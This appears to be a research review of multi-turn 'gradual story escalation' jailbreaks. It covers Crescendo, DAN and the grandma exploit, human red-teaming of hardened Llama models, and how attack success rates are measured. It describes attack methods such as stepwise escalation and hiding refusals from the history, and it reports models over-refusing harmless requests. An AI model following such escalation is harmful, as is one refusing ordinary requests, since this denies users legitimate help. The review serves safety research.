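# Gradual story escalation over many turns against models trained to resist single-turn role-play

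## What is gradual story escalation, and how does it differ from a single role-play prompt?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. A jailbreak is any wording or arrangement of the input that gets the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks use fiction. In a one-shot fictional frame, the user sends a single message that both sets up a character or story and makes the request. In gradual story escalation, the user and the model build a story in small steps over many turns, until it contains content the model would refuse to write if asked directly.

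A hardened model has extra training to resist attempts to get around its refusals. Much of that training uses single messages. It is an open question how well the model resists a story that builds gradually to the same request over many messages.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest safety training example pairs a request with the reply the developer would prefer. If the request is harmful, the preferred reply is a refusal, and training makes this reply more probable after that request. Preference learning adds a rejected reply and trains the model to favor the preferred one over it. *TRACE* (2026), a method for making models safer in long conversations, uses 400 such triples. The preferred replies are short, with a median of 14 words, and the data contain no multi-turn dialogue, meaning several exchanges in which the model sees all the earlier ones. *TRACE* states that the method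 assumes training on single requests carries over to conversations.

Models often generate their own safety-training examples. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model answered each harmful prompt three times, and once more with an instruction to refuse. When the answers included both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply, the refusal became the preferred reply and the unsafe one the rejected reply. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying them, can also start from the model's own replies. In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a small model wrote eight replies to each harmful prompt, and the researchers kept only the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe replies, since the model learns nothing when all the replies are alike in safety. All of these examples are single-turn, with one user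 message and one model reply.

Most publicly available safety data also consist of single exchanges. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), the widely used BeaverTails set holds 333,000 question-and-answer pairs, while SafeDialBench, a multi-turn test set, holds 4,053 dialogues. In the samples of 8,000 used in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026), BeaverTails prompts averaged 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), while multi-turn conversations averaged 2,809.

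One exception is the set of 30,000 attack conversations that Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) released for safety training in *X-Teaming*. They put it at 20 times the size of the previous best set of its kind. An older collection from Anthropic has 38,961 multi-turn conversations. Anthropic gathered it to study how people attack models, but *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists it among the safety data for an open model. Safety data made for training are scarce in any format. Of the 144 open safety datasets in the review *SafetyPrompts* (2024), 112 serve only for evaluation. The leading companies keep their safety data private, so outsiders cannot say how many conversations went into their models.

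### "Do Anything Now"

Persona prompts entered safety training because they were widespread and easy to copy. The best known is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted online over about a year, and traced the first DAN prompt to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. The prompt cast ChatGPT as a character called DAN and repeatedly told it that DAN had no rules to follow. Other users used a story instead, as in the "grandma exploit" described in Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023). They had the chatbot play a grandmother whose bedtime story contained the forbidden instructions.

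Developers can add an attack that fits into one message directly to a training set. According to a press report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI was doing this by March 2023, using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. The paper searched single-turn chat logs for tricks that users had tried, then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests with two to seven of those tricks each. It paired each rewritten request with the refusal already written for the plain one, which was meant to teach models to refuse a harmful request even when it is disguised. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompt–response pairs, including harmless requests that look like attacks.

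Versions of a small model, Llama 2 7B, were trained on different data mixtures, and each was attacked with single messages. The first two columns of figures give the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attempts in which the model produces the forbidden content.

| Training data | ASR, DAN-type prompts | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
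| Plus older public safety data, including DAN prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Plus WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plus WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plus all four parts of WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

In the second row, older safety data that included DAN prompts more than halved the success of DAN-type prompts but did almost nothing against other kinds of attack. The model may have learned to spot DAN and little else. Another possible explanation, given in the paper, is that the preferred replies in the older sets were often only the better of two poor ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The full WildJailbreak set did better on both tests, though its 1.7% figure comes from attacks built the same way as its training examples.

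Shen and colleagues found similar brittleness in a commercial product. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tried worked less than a tenth of the time. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had not disclosed the safeguard, which may have been a separate filter rather than training.

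### The harbour story

Suppose a model has one harmless rule, that it must not write swear words. This example follows a profanity experiment in *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), which describes a jailbreak that builds up gradually. A user sends one message telling the model to play a sailor who swears in every line. A model hardened against single-turn role-play refuses because its training included hundreds of similar messages.

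Another user asks for a description of a harbour at dawn. On the second turn, the user asks who works there, and the model invents a crew with a short-tempered boatswain. On the third, a crate slips and lands on the boatswain's foot, and on the fourth, a rival crew starts laughing. On the fifth, the user asks for the quarrel as dialogue, and the model writes a version that is rough but clean. On the sixth, the user says the crew sound too polite for dockhands and asks for another draft. The model then writes the lines it refused to write for the first user.

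No message in the harbour story states the whole request. A DAN prompt puts the character, the permission and the demand in one message, and *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, treats this as usual for single-turn attacks. The sixth harbour message, read alone, is a complaint about flat dialogue, so a safety check that scores one prompt at a time has nothing to flag. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that such checks have this weakness against any gradual build-up, with or without a story.

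The model has also written much of the story itself. Before each new reply, it reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the sixth turn, the boatswain, the temper and the quarrel are in the model's own words, whereas the sailor came entirely from the user. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the original paper on Crescendo, suggests that this matters because models tend to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The paper offers this as an intuition, and Crescendo is not specific to fiction.

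The steps are also small. Only a handful of words separate rough dialogue from swearing, so the request in the sixth turn goes only slightly beyond the fifth, even though the answer breaks the rule outright. Russinovich and Salem compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The comparison describes the pattern but does not show that anything similar happens inside a model.

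A six-turn story is also longer than a single message, and it gives the user more chances to try again. Any of these differences could account for a higher failure rate, so comparing only the sailor and the harbour cannot show which difference caused it.

### Counting failures

Every ASR depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, together with automatic judges, so that researchers could test attacks and defences on the same footing. They reserve 410 of the behaviours for the final test and forbid tuning on them. For a single behaviour *y* they define

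$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are the *N* inputs the attack produces, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply to *x*ᵢ, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

It is fairly clear what the formula counts as an attempt when each test is a single message, but in a conversation an attempt could be the whole exchange or each reply. Suppose a researcher runs 50 harbour stories of six turns, and in 20 of them only the last reply contains swearing. The ASR is 40% per conversation and under 7% per reply. Studies normally count conversations, but they stop them at different points. Rahman and colleagues had a judge score every reply from 1 to 5, allowed seven turns in their main tests, and recorded a success as soon as one reply scored 5. *ADVERSA* (2026) used a panel of judges and up to ten rounds, and ended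 a conversation early if the attacking model refused twice in a row.

The judges also disagree with one another. GPT-4o, the main judge used by Rahman and colleagues, agreed with the HarmBench classifier on 84.5% of the replies they collected, but with LlamaGuard 3, another safety classifier, on only 69%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in behaviours, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. That seems right when the success rates in different papers are close. Comparisons within one study that uses the same judge throughout are more reliable.

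Researchers also have to choose between replay and adaptive tests. A replay test sends the same prewritten user turns to every model. In an adaptive test, each user turn responds to the model's last reply. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, used both approaches. Their attacking model wrote a series of turns in advance, based on predicted replies, and could revise them after receiving the real ones. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) classifies attacks by whether the user turns adapt to the model's replies. *ADVERSA* uses an adaptive test, in which the attacking model reads the full history before writing each new turn.

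Replaying a fixed script is easy and gives every model identical user turns, but the script can stop making sense. If the model makes its boatswain placid on the second turn, a prewritten fourth turn about his famous temper no longer fits the story, and the conversation may end without swearing for reasons unrelated to safety. Russinovich and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to building fixed multi-turn datasets. An adaptive test adjusts later turns to fit the model's replies, but then no two models face the same conversation, and the result depends partly on the attacker's skill. For years the choice between the two methods hardly came up, because researchers evaluated defences mainly on single-turn attacks, as *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) noted.

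### Why not refuse dark stories?

A model could block every harbour story by refusing to write about angry sailors, but the same approach would also rule out crime novels, war novels and horror. Dark content is common in fiction, so it is weak evidence of what a user wants. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled 23,191 scenes with characters such as Jean Valjean and Joffrey Baratheon, and labelled 47% of them negative in emotional tone. The role-play format is weak evidence too. When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories.

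Over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests, is easy to produce by accident. The model in the table above that was trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, includes a more extreme case. One of its comparison models, K2-V2 70B Instruct, handled 99.6% of harmful jailbreak prompts correctly but only 5.7% of harmless ones. Judged by ASR alone, it would look nearly perfect. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests to the training data in the same form as the harmful ones, as WildJailbreak and *How I Aligned Your Model* both do. For long stories, that would mean adding long, dark, harmless stories.

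Writers already run into this problem. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) tested AI tools on the design of interactive fiction and reported that "overzealous safety filters" blocked harmless prompts, including four with Claude Fable 5. These blocks may not reflect the model's training, because a filter can be a separate program that screens messages.

Yi and colleagues had a range of leading models play 800 characters and scored how well each performance fitted the part. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. They attribute the drop to safety training and may be right, but they did not compare the same model with and without it. Most of the drop also came between flawed but good characters and merely selfish ones, which is earlier than their explanation might suggest, since selfish characters seldom need to say anything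 a safety rule forbids.

The model can also keep a rule without refusing. On the sixth turn of the harbour story, it could write that the boatswain swore for a full minute without repeating himself, and carry on with the scene.

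## How much more often do hardened models fail over many turns?

Language models, including hardened ones, fail more often over several turns than on single messages. Estimates of the difference run from about 3 to 65 percentage points. Some of that range reflects real variation between models, and the rest comes from how researchers ran the tests. Nearly all of the figures cover multi-turn attacks in general, in which fiction is only one of several tactics.

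### Crescendo, an early measurement

The 2024 Crescendo attack starts with a general question about a topic. In each later message, the user builds on the model's last reply and asks for slightly more, so they never have to spell out the forbidden request. Russinovich and colleagues first ran it by hand on seven chat models, with ten tasks each and up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of the 70 model-task pairs, although in two of them a filter on Google's Gemini service caught the finished output.

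They then automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote each message after reading the target's replies, for up to ten rounds per conversation. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused message and tried another, up to ten times, so the conversation history left out most refusals. A GPT-4 judge scored the replies. It sometimes recorded a completed task as a failure because the content was unsafe, so the researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to catch such mistakes.

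The main test used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, with ten separate runs per request. The researchers ran three rival attacks the same way. PAIR keeps rewriting a single message, many-shot jailbreaking puts about a hundred examples of bad behaviour in one long message, and the Contextual Interaction Attack sends several turns that a model has written in advance.

| Attack | GPT-4, average of all runs | GPT-4, at least once in ten | Gemini Pro, average of all runs | Gemini Pro, at least once in ten |
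|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

Crescendo's two figures for GPT-4, 56.2% and 98%, come from the same 500 conversations. Let *s*ₖᵣ be 1 if run *r* on task *k* succeeded and 0 if it failed. Then

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\sum_{r=1}^{10} s_{kr} \qquad\quad \text{at least once} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\max_{r}\, s_{kr}$$

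The second formula gives a task full credit for a single success. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That is 65% when *p* is 10%, and 89% when *p* is 20%. The 98% therefore means that the attack succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks, perhaps only once on some of them. The rival attacks also failed on the remaining task, a request about driving someone to suicide.

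The average estimates how often one attempt succeeds, while the other figure is closer to what a determined user can achieve by starting over. Repetition also helps single-message attacks, raising PAIR's success rate from 40% to 76%. Comparing Crescendo's 98% with PAIR's 40% would therefore attribute an effect of the extra runs to the extra turns.

The paper reports that Crescendo beat its rivals on GPT-4 by 29% to 61%, measured as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, it led PAIR by 16 and the weakest rival, Chain of Attack, by 34.

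Using several turns did not always make an attack more successful. The Contextual Interaction Attack did slightly worse than both single-message methods on GPT-4 and somewhat better than both on Gemini Pro. The content of the early turns may matter more, as a side experiment on Llama 2 70B suggests. In that experiment, leaving out the opening turn made the model much less likely to comply at the end.

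These results provide little evidence about hardened models, because GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had the ordinary safety training of their time and are now several generations old. The results also provide little evidence about stories, since only three of the 15 further tasks that the researchers wrote asked for a story or a scene from one.

### Human testers against four hardened models

Later in 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, tried to jailbreak four models with extra hardening. Their paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compares human testers with automated attacks that send a single message.

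All four models started out as Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. The defences, known by their abbreviations, work in different ways:

- RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. RR tends to break into gibberish at that point. CYGNET is a commercial product from the company Gray Swan AI.
- LAT trains the model to keep refusing while the trainers disturb its internal activity.
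- DERTA trains the model to break off and refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

The researchers left out defences built against one particular attack, since those might do well on that attack and badly on everything else.

The testers covered 240 behaviours from HarmBench, all of its standard and contextual test items except those on copyright. For each behaviour, a tester had 30 minutes in a chat window and could send any number of messages. Testers could choose among three settings for the randomness of replies, but they could not see inside the model or edit its replies. Most had previously tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

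If the first tester got only part of the forbidden content, a second started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A human reviewer then checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried, and a second reviewer checked that result. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify the approved successes and discarded any it did not label harmful. It labelled between 88% and 94% of them harmful, depending on the defence, so the human figures are, if anything, slightly low.

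The six automated attacks included PAIR and two methods that use the model's internal workings to search for an effective message. In the combined column, a behaviour counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
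| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | 0% (developers' own tests) |

The testers beat the combined attacks by 19.6 points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. DERTA's gap is the smallest because DERTA was already weak against single messages, so a small gap between single-turn and multi-turn results can mean that a model resists both kinds of attack poorly.

The two figures in the CYGNET row may not be directly comparable. Scale AI did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET, so the 0% comes from the developers' paper, which may have used different standing instructions for the model. CYGNET's chat interface ends a conversation once the defence detects harmful content. The testers used a version that let them continue past that point, but the 70.4% counts only successes before it. Including later successes would raise the figure to 77.5%.

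The single-message results also predicted poorly which defence would hold up best. RR and LAT had similar failure rates against the combined attacks, at 8.3% and 10.0%, but human testers succeeded far more often against LAT. CYGNET had the best single-message results of the four defences but did worse than RR against human testers.

### What the testers did

Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn. Scale AI's paper says they "required" more than one turn, but the evidence doesn't show that. The testers could use as many turns as they liked, many of their usual tactics depend on having several, and nobody checked whether the same requests could have worked in one well-written message.

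Testers succeeded in 685 conversations across the four defences. They labelled each one with its main tactic, from a list that Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects.

| Main tactic | What it involves | Approximate share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asking plainly for the forbidden content | 33% |
| Obfuscation | Burying the request in harmless text or symbols | 24% |
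| Hidden intention streamline | Sending turns that look harmless one by one but add up to the request | 22% |
| Request framing | Giving the request a context, such as fiction, urgency or emotion | 13% |
| Echoing, injection and output format | Having the model expand on a harmful statement, include set content or follow a set format | 8% |

"Hidden intention streamline", which the researchers liken to Crescendo, is the closest match to gradual build-up and accounts for just over a fifth of the successes. Request framing covers fiction as well as urgent and emotional appeals and requests framed as code, so fiction was the main tactic in fewer than one in eight successes. Scale AI also defines fiction broadly, to include hypothetical questions and false premises as well as stories and characters.

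Testers could record only one tactic per conversation, although many conversations combined several. They might have recorded a story built up over ten turns under either heading. The data therefore contain no count of gradual story escalation, and adding or multiplying the 22% and 13% would not produce one.

A third of the successes were labelled as direct requests, which is surprising for models hardened to refuse. On DERTA, direct requests made up more than half of the successes. Since only about 8% of all successes took a single turn, most of the direct requests must have needed some follow-up. One tester described having to explain the same thing to DERTA several times before it complied. Repeating an explanation this way takes several turns but involves no gradual escalation.

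In an optional survey, several testers wrote that fiction, normally one of their most reliable tactics, worked less well than usual on these models. Testers disagreed about LAT. One called it more resistant to fiction than other models, while others reported good results. These are impressions from a small group, but they fit the low share for request framing and are compatible with the idea that hardening had covered one-shot fictional frames better than other tactics.

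The testers reported that earlier turns sometimes made their attacks harder. Once RR had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was useless, and they had to restart or return to an earlier point. It was similarly hard to get LAT to comply after a refusal, but testers could often get DERTA to do so. Under some defences, then, a refusal may make a model less likely to comply later in the conversation, which is the reverse of what happens in the harbour story.

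Some of this resistance made the models less useful to ordinary users. One tester reported that RR could produce gibberish when asked what doctors do, because the answer was likely to mention disease. Another found all the models too safe and would not have wanted to use any of them. Despite this over-refusal, the models still produced forbidden content for more than half of the behaviours.

### People and programs had different advantages

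The researchers warn against reading their table as a one-to-one comparison of automated and human attacks, which were tested under very different conditions. The automated attacks had to succeed with one message, while people could hold a conversation. Two of the six automated attacks could use the model's internal workings, which people could not see. People could also vary the randomness of the replies. The automated attacks stopped after a set amount of computation and the people after 30 minutes, and there is no obvious way to convert one limit into the other. Human testing also cost far more.

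Skill is probably the most important difference. An experienced tester with half an hour might beat these six programs even when limited to a single message. Giving the same testers the same 30 minutes but only one message per conversation would check this, and the researchers suggest restricting testers to a single turn as future work. Without such a test, the 20 to 65 points measure the combined effect of extra turns, human judgement and a chance to adapt, so the effect of turns alone could be much smaller.

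The human figure is also a kind of at-least-once rate, because a behaviour counted as a success if any of up to three testers succeeded at any point in their 30 minutes, however many messages had failed before. Successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The 75.4% for LAT means that a skilled person can usually get what they want within about half an hour, not that three quarters of hostile conversations succeed.

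In a smaller experiment, the same company tested RMU, a method that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, compared with 25.6% for the combined automated attacks. They had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total, so this result is not comparable with the other four results. It does suggest that multi-turn weaknesses are not limited to refusal training.

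Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). The company removed sensitive material and all the models' replies. Other researchers can replay the user messages against a new model, but as with any replay test, the fixed messages may not fit the new model's replies.

### MultiBreak and the number of turns

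In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed the MHJ conversations on newer models and built a much larger set of their own, with 10,389 conversations of two to six turns covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. They fine-tuned open models to write the user's side of each conversation in advance, then tested these scripts on four other open models. They kept a conversation only if it succeeded in at least three quarters of the combinations of model and judge. They then retrained the writing models on the conversations they kept and repeated the process.

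In the paper's tests, these conversations succeeded more often than single messages aimed at the same harmful requests, and the advantage grew with the number of turns. For the types of request where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

That figure probably overstates the effect of turns. A different program, ADV-LLM, generated the single messages, so the comparison is also between two attack-writing programs. The conversations had already been filtered for success. The researchers also chose the categories where single messages did worst, which is where the difference was likely to look largest, since some of those low scores will have been bad luck.

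An experiment in the appendix avoids most of these problems. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from another dataset, sent each one unchanged, and also used their writing models to turn the same requests into conversations. They report no filtering for success at this stage.

| Model | Original request, one message | Conversation of 2–6 turns | Conversation of 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
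| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |

The gap for conversations of two to six turns is now between 3 and 13 points. Going beyond six turns added a point or two on two of the models and lowered the rate on Llama. The longer conversations kept slightly less closely to the original request, which may partly explain this. Each 8% figure represents only four successes out of 50 requests, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The comparison also favors the conversations in one way, because the single messages came straight from the source dataset and were not made more persuasive. None of the three models had special hardening.

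I would put more trust in the small gaps than in the 44.8 points.

The filtered conversations still show what a well-chosen attack can do. On GPT-4.1 mini, they succeeded 74.8% of the time on the first attempt and 88.4% within ten attempts, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard.

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of judge, and neither judge is dependable across models. On DeepSeek-R1 7B, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of the MultiBreak conversations as successes, while GPT-4o mini classified 26.6% as successes. When people checked a sample of that model's replies, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 13% of the time. On GPT-4.1 mini, they agreed with Llama Guard 79% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 91% of the time.

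The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results for GPT-5, a stronger model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers made 880 new conversations, tuned against a smaller OpenAI model. GPT-5 failed on 32.4% of them according to Llama Guard and 54.9% according to GPT-4o mini. The two judges' rates were 8.7% and 42.2% on the replayed MHJ conversations, and 0.6% and 51.9% on CoSafe, an older multi-turn set. GPT-5 is clearly not immune, but these figures don't show whether it fails rarely or about half the time. The test also included no single messages for comparison.

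### Commercial models in 2026

Developers now test multi-turn safety separately. Anthropic reported single-turn and multi-turn results in different parts of a June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed jailbreak prompts from multi-turn jailbreaks, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate multi-turn section.

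The companies' summaries mostly compare each model with its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless replies to single harmful messages, and that its multi-turn behaviour was in line with that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It also said that Opus 5's replies in sensitive contexts were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing. For both models, safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, improved results in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

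OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, including severe ones where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. The harbour story has that structure, but the description could equally apply to a user who gradually reveals a dangerous situation without intending to attack the model. Statements like these indicate whether a new model has improved on an old one, but not how far apart its single-turn and multi-turn failure rates are. Both companies also released newer models in November 2026.

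Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, has published single-turn and multi-turn ASR for a group of commercial models. Every model it tested remained open to some multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn ASR for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 points lower with reasoning mode on, so a single setting can matter more than whether the test is single-turn or multi-turn. Cisco used different attack techniques for single messages and for conversations, so the number of turns is again not the only difference between the tests.

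| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 9 points | 5 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 22 points | 9 times |

The ratios look dramatic because the single-turn failure rates are so low. Both models still resisted at least three quarters of the multi-turn attacks, far more than the hardened models of 2024 resisted from Scale AI's testers, though this may be partly because Cisco's attacks were weaker. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would find the two models half a point apart and miss that GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as the other model over several turns.

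## How much of the failure is specific to stories and role-play?

No study has directly measured how much of the failure is specific to stories and role-play. A single fictional message can get a model past its refusals, and models also give way over many turns when there is no story. It is unknown whether gradually building up a story weakens refusals more than gradually building up any other subject.

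### Frame, persona and build-up

A fictional frame presents the content as part of an invented situation. A persona is a character whose voice the model takes on. Gradual escalation can happen on any subject, with or without a fictional frame or a persona. Researchers often group these together as "role-play", although some classifications, such as that in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), list role play and fictional framing as separate types of attack.

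The one-message request for a swearing sailor relies on a persona and has almost no story. The harbour conversation has a story and builds up gradually, but it has no persona because the model narrates throughout. Another user could build up to the same words without a story or a persona by asking about the history of dockside slang, then how insults varied between ports, and finally for a fuller list. If the model broke its no-swearing rule as often in the slang conversation as in the harbour one, the story would have added nothing.

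No published study seems to make that comparison. The closest ones each change something different:

- Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, add and remove the persona and the scenario within a single message.
- Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, compare models with and without a persona over long, harmless conversations.
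- Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, keep the persona and vary the number of turns.
- Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, vary the number of turns without assigning a character or a story.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, run a multi-turn attack that assigns a role, then take away either the role or the history.
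- Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, let an attacking model choose among 40 persuasion tactics, one of which is storytelling.

### Fiction in a single message

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a single message with a narrative frame succeeded in 71.3% of attempts across 26 models. The rate ranged from 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. In an earlier test, requests written as poems succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models. Poems don't need a plot or characters, so some of the effect may come from unusual literary form rather than from fiction.

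Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. To see what each part contributes, they tested all eight combinations on models from three families. A part that had little effect on its own could become influential when other parts were present. A test that adds a story to a bare request could therefore underestimate the story's effect in a fuller prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, studied a multi-turn attack with a nonfictional setting and found that making the request concrete mattered more than the background.

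The wording of a persona also makes a large difference. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, used an automated search to improve persona descriptions over 40 generations. The 35 most successful personas raised the ASR on HarmBench requests from 2.8% to 74.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, again in single messages. A persona written by an ordinary user, without such a search, would probably raise it much less.

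### Characters in long conversations

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, through more than 100 rounds of harmless conversation. They cut each conversation off at various points and asked either an unsafe question or a harmless one that looked similar. At the start, models complied with more of the unsafe questions when playing a character than when not. As the conversation went on, they stayed in character less and refused more of the unsafe questions, until they behaved much like the same models without a character.

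The models also refused more of the harmless questions as interview-style conversations went on. One model, playing a witch, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show but refused it after 102 rounds.

A persona and a long conversation are evidently not enough to weaken a model's refusals. However, the earlier turns never led up to the unsafe question, so the experiment does not cover a case like the harbour story, where each turn prepares for the next.

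The results look different when the user keeps pushing. Liao and colleagues had ten models play companion characters while another model, acting as the user, tried to draw out a particular harmful behaviour. The average attack success rate rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn ones. It rose from 1.2% to 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 23.0% to 57.9% for Qwen3 32B. Many of the behaviours, such as manipulating or controlling the user, concern how a companion treats people rather than what information it gives out. Every model played a character, so the study cannot show how much the role-play contributed.

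Salmani and Lewis found a steep decline in safe replies with no assigned character or story. They gave an attacking model one of two harmful goals and had it keep pressing three open models. The models answered safely 85% to 100% of the time in their first reply, 38% to 61% by the sixth, and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. These numbers are rough because they come from two goals and one automatic judge, but persistent pressure can clearly work without a story.

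### Taking away the role or the history

Li, Zhang and colleagues study an attack called STAR, which gives the conversation a role that suits the request and maintains it for up to seven turns. Another model softens the request, writes each message in response to the replies so far, and keeps refusals out of the stored history. The complete attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B on 94% of the requests in the JailbreakBench collection.

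Removing the role lowered the failure rate by 17.8%, and sending the messages separately, with no shared history, lowered it by 25.5%. The model still failed on about three quarters of the requests without the role and about 70% without the history, whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original rate. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history.

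Most of STAR's roles were professional experts, such as a marketing consultant, rather than characters in a story, so the role result doesn't measure the effect of fiction either. The two reductions can't be added together, because a role may have a larger effect when the conversation history reinforces it.

In further tests, the researchers kept the final message the same and changed what came before it. Shuffling the earlier exchanges made the model less likely to comply, so order evidently matters as well as content, at least for this attack. Compliance also fell when they shortened the earlier exchanges or inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation.

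A measure of internal activity linked to refusal fell from 2.35 for the plain request to 0.13 after the first turn, then changed only slightly. This looks more like a sudden change when the role appears than a gradual one, although the softened wording appeared at the same time and may be partly responsible. These measurements come from one small model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

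### Storytelling in PsychJail

Feng and colleagues come closest to a figure for storytelling itself. They trained their attacking model to choose a tactic for each message, with up to five messages per conversation, and tested it on four small open models. For each tactic *c* they calculated

$$\text{break rate}(c) = \frac{\text{turns using } c \text{ on which the model first failed}}{\text{all turns using } c \text{ while the model had not yet failed}}$$

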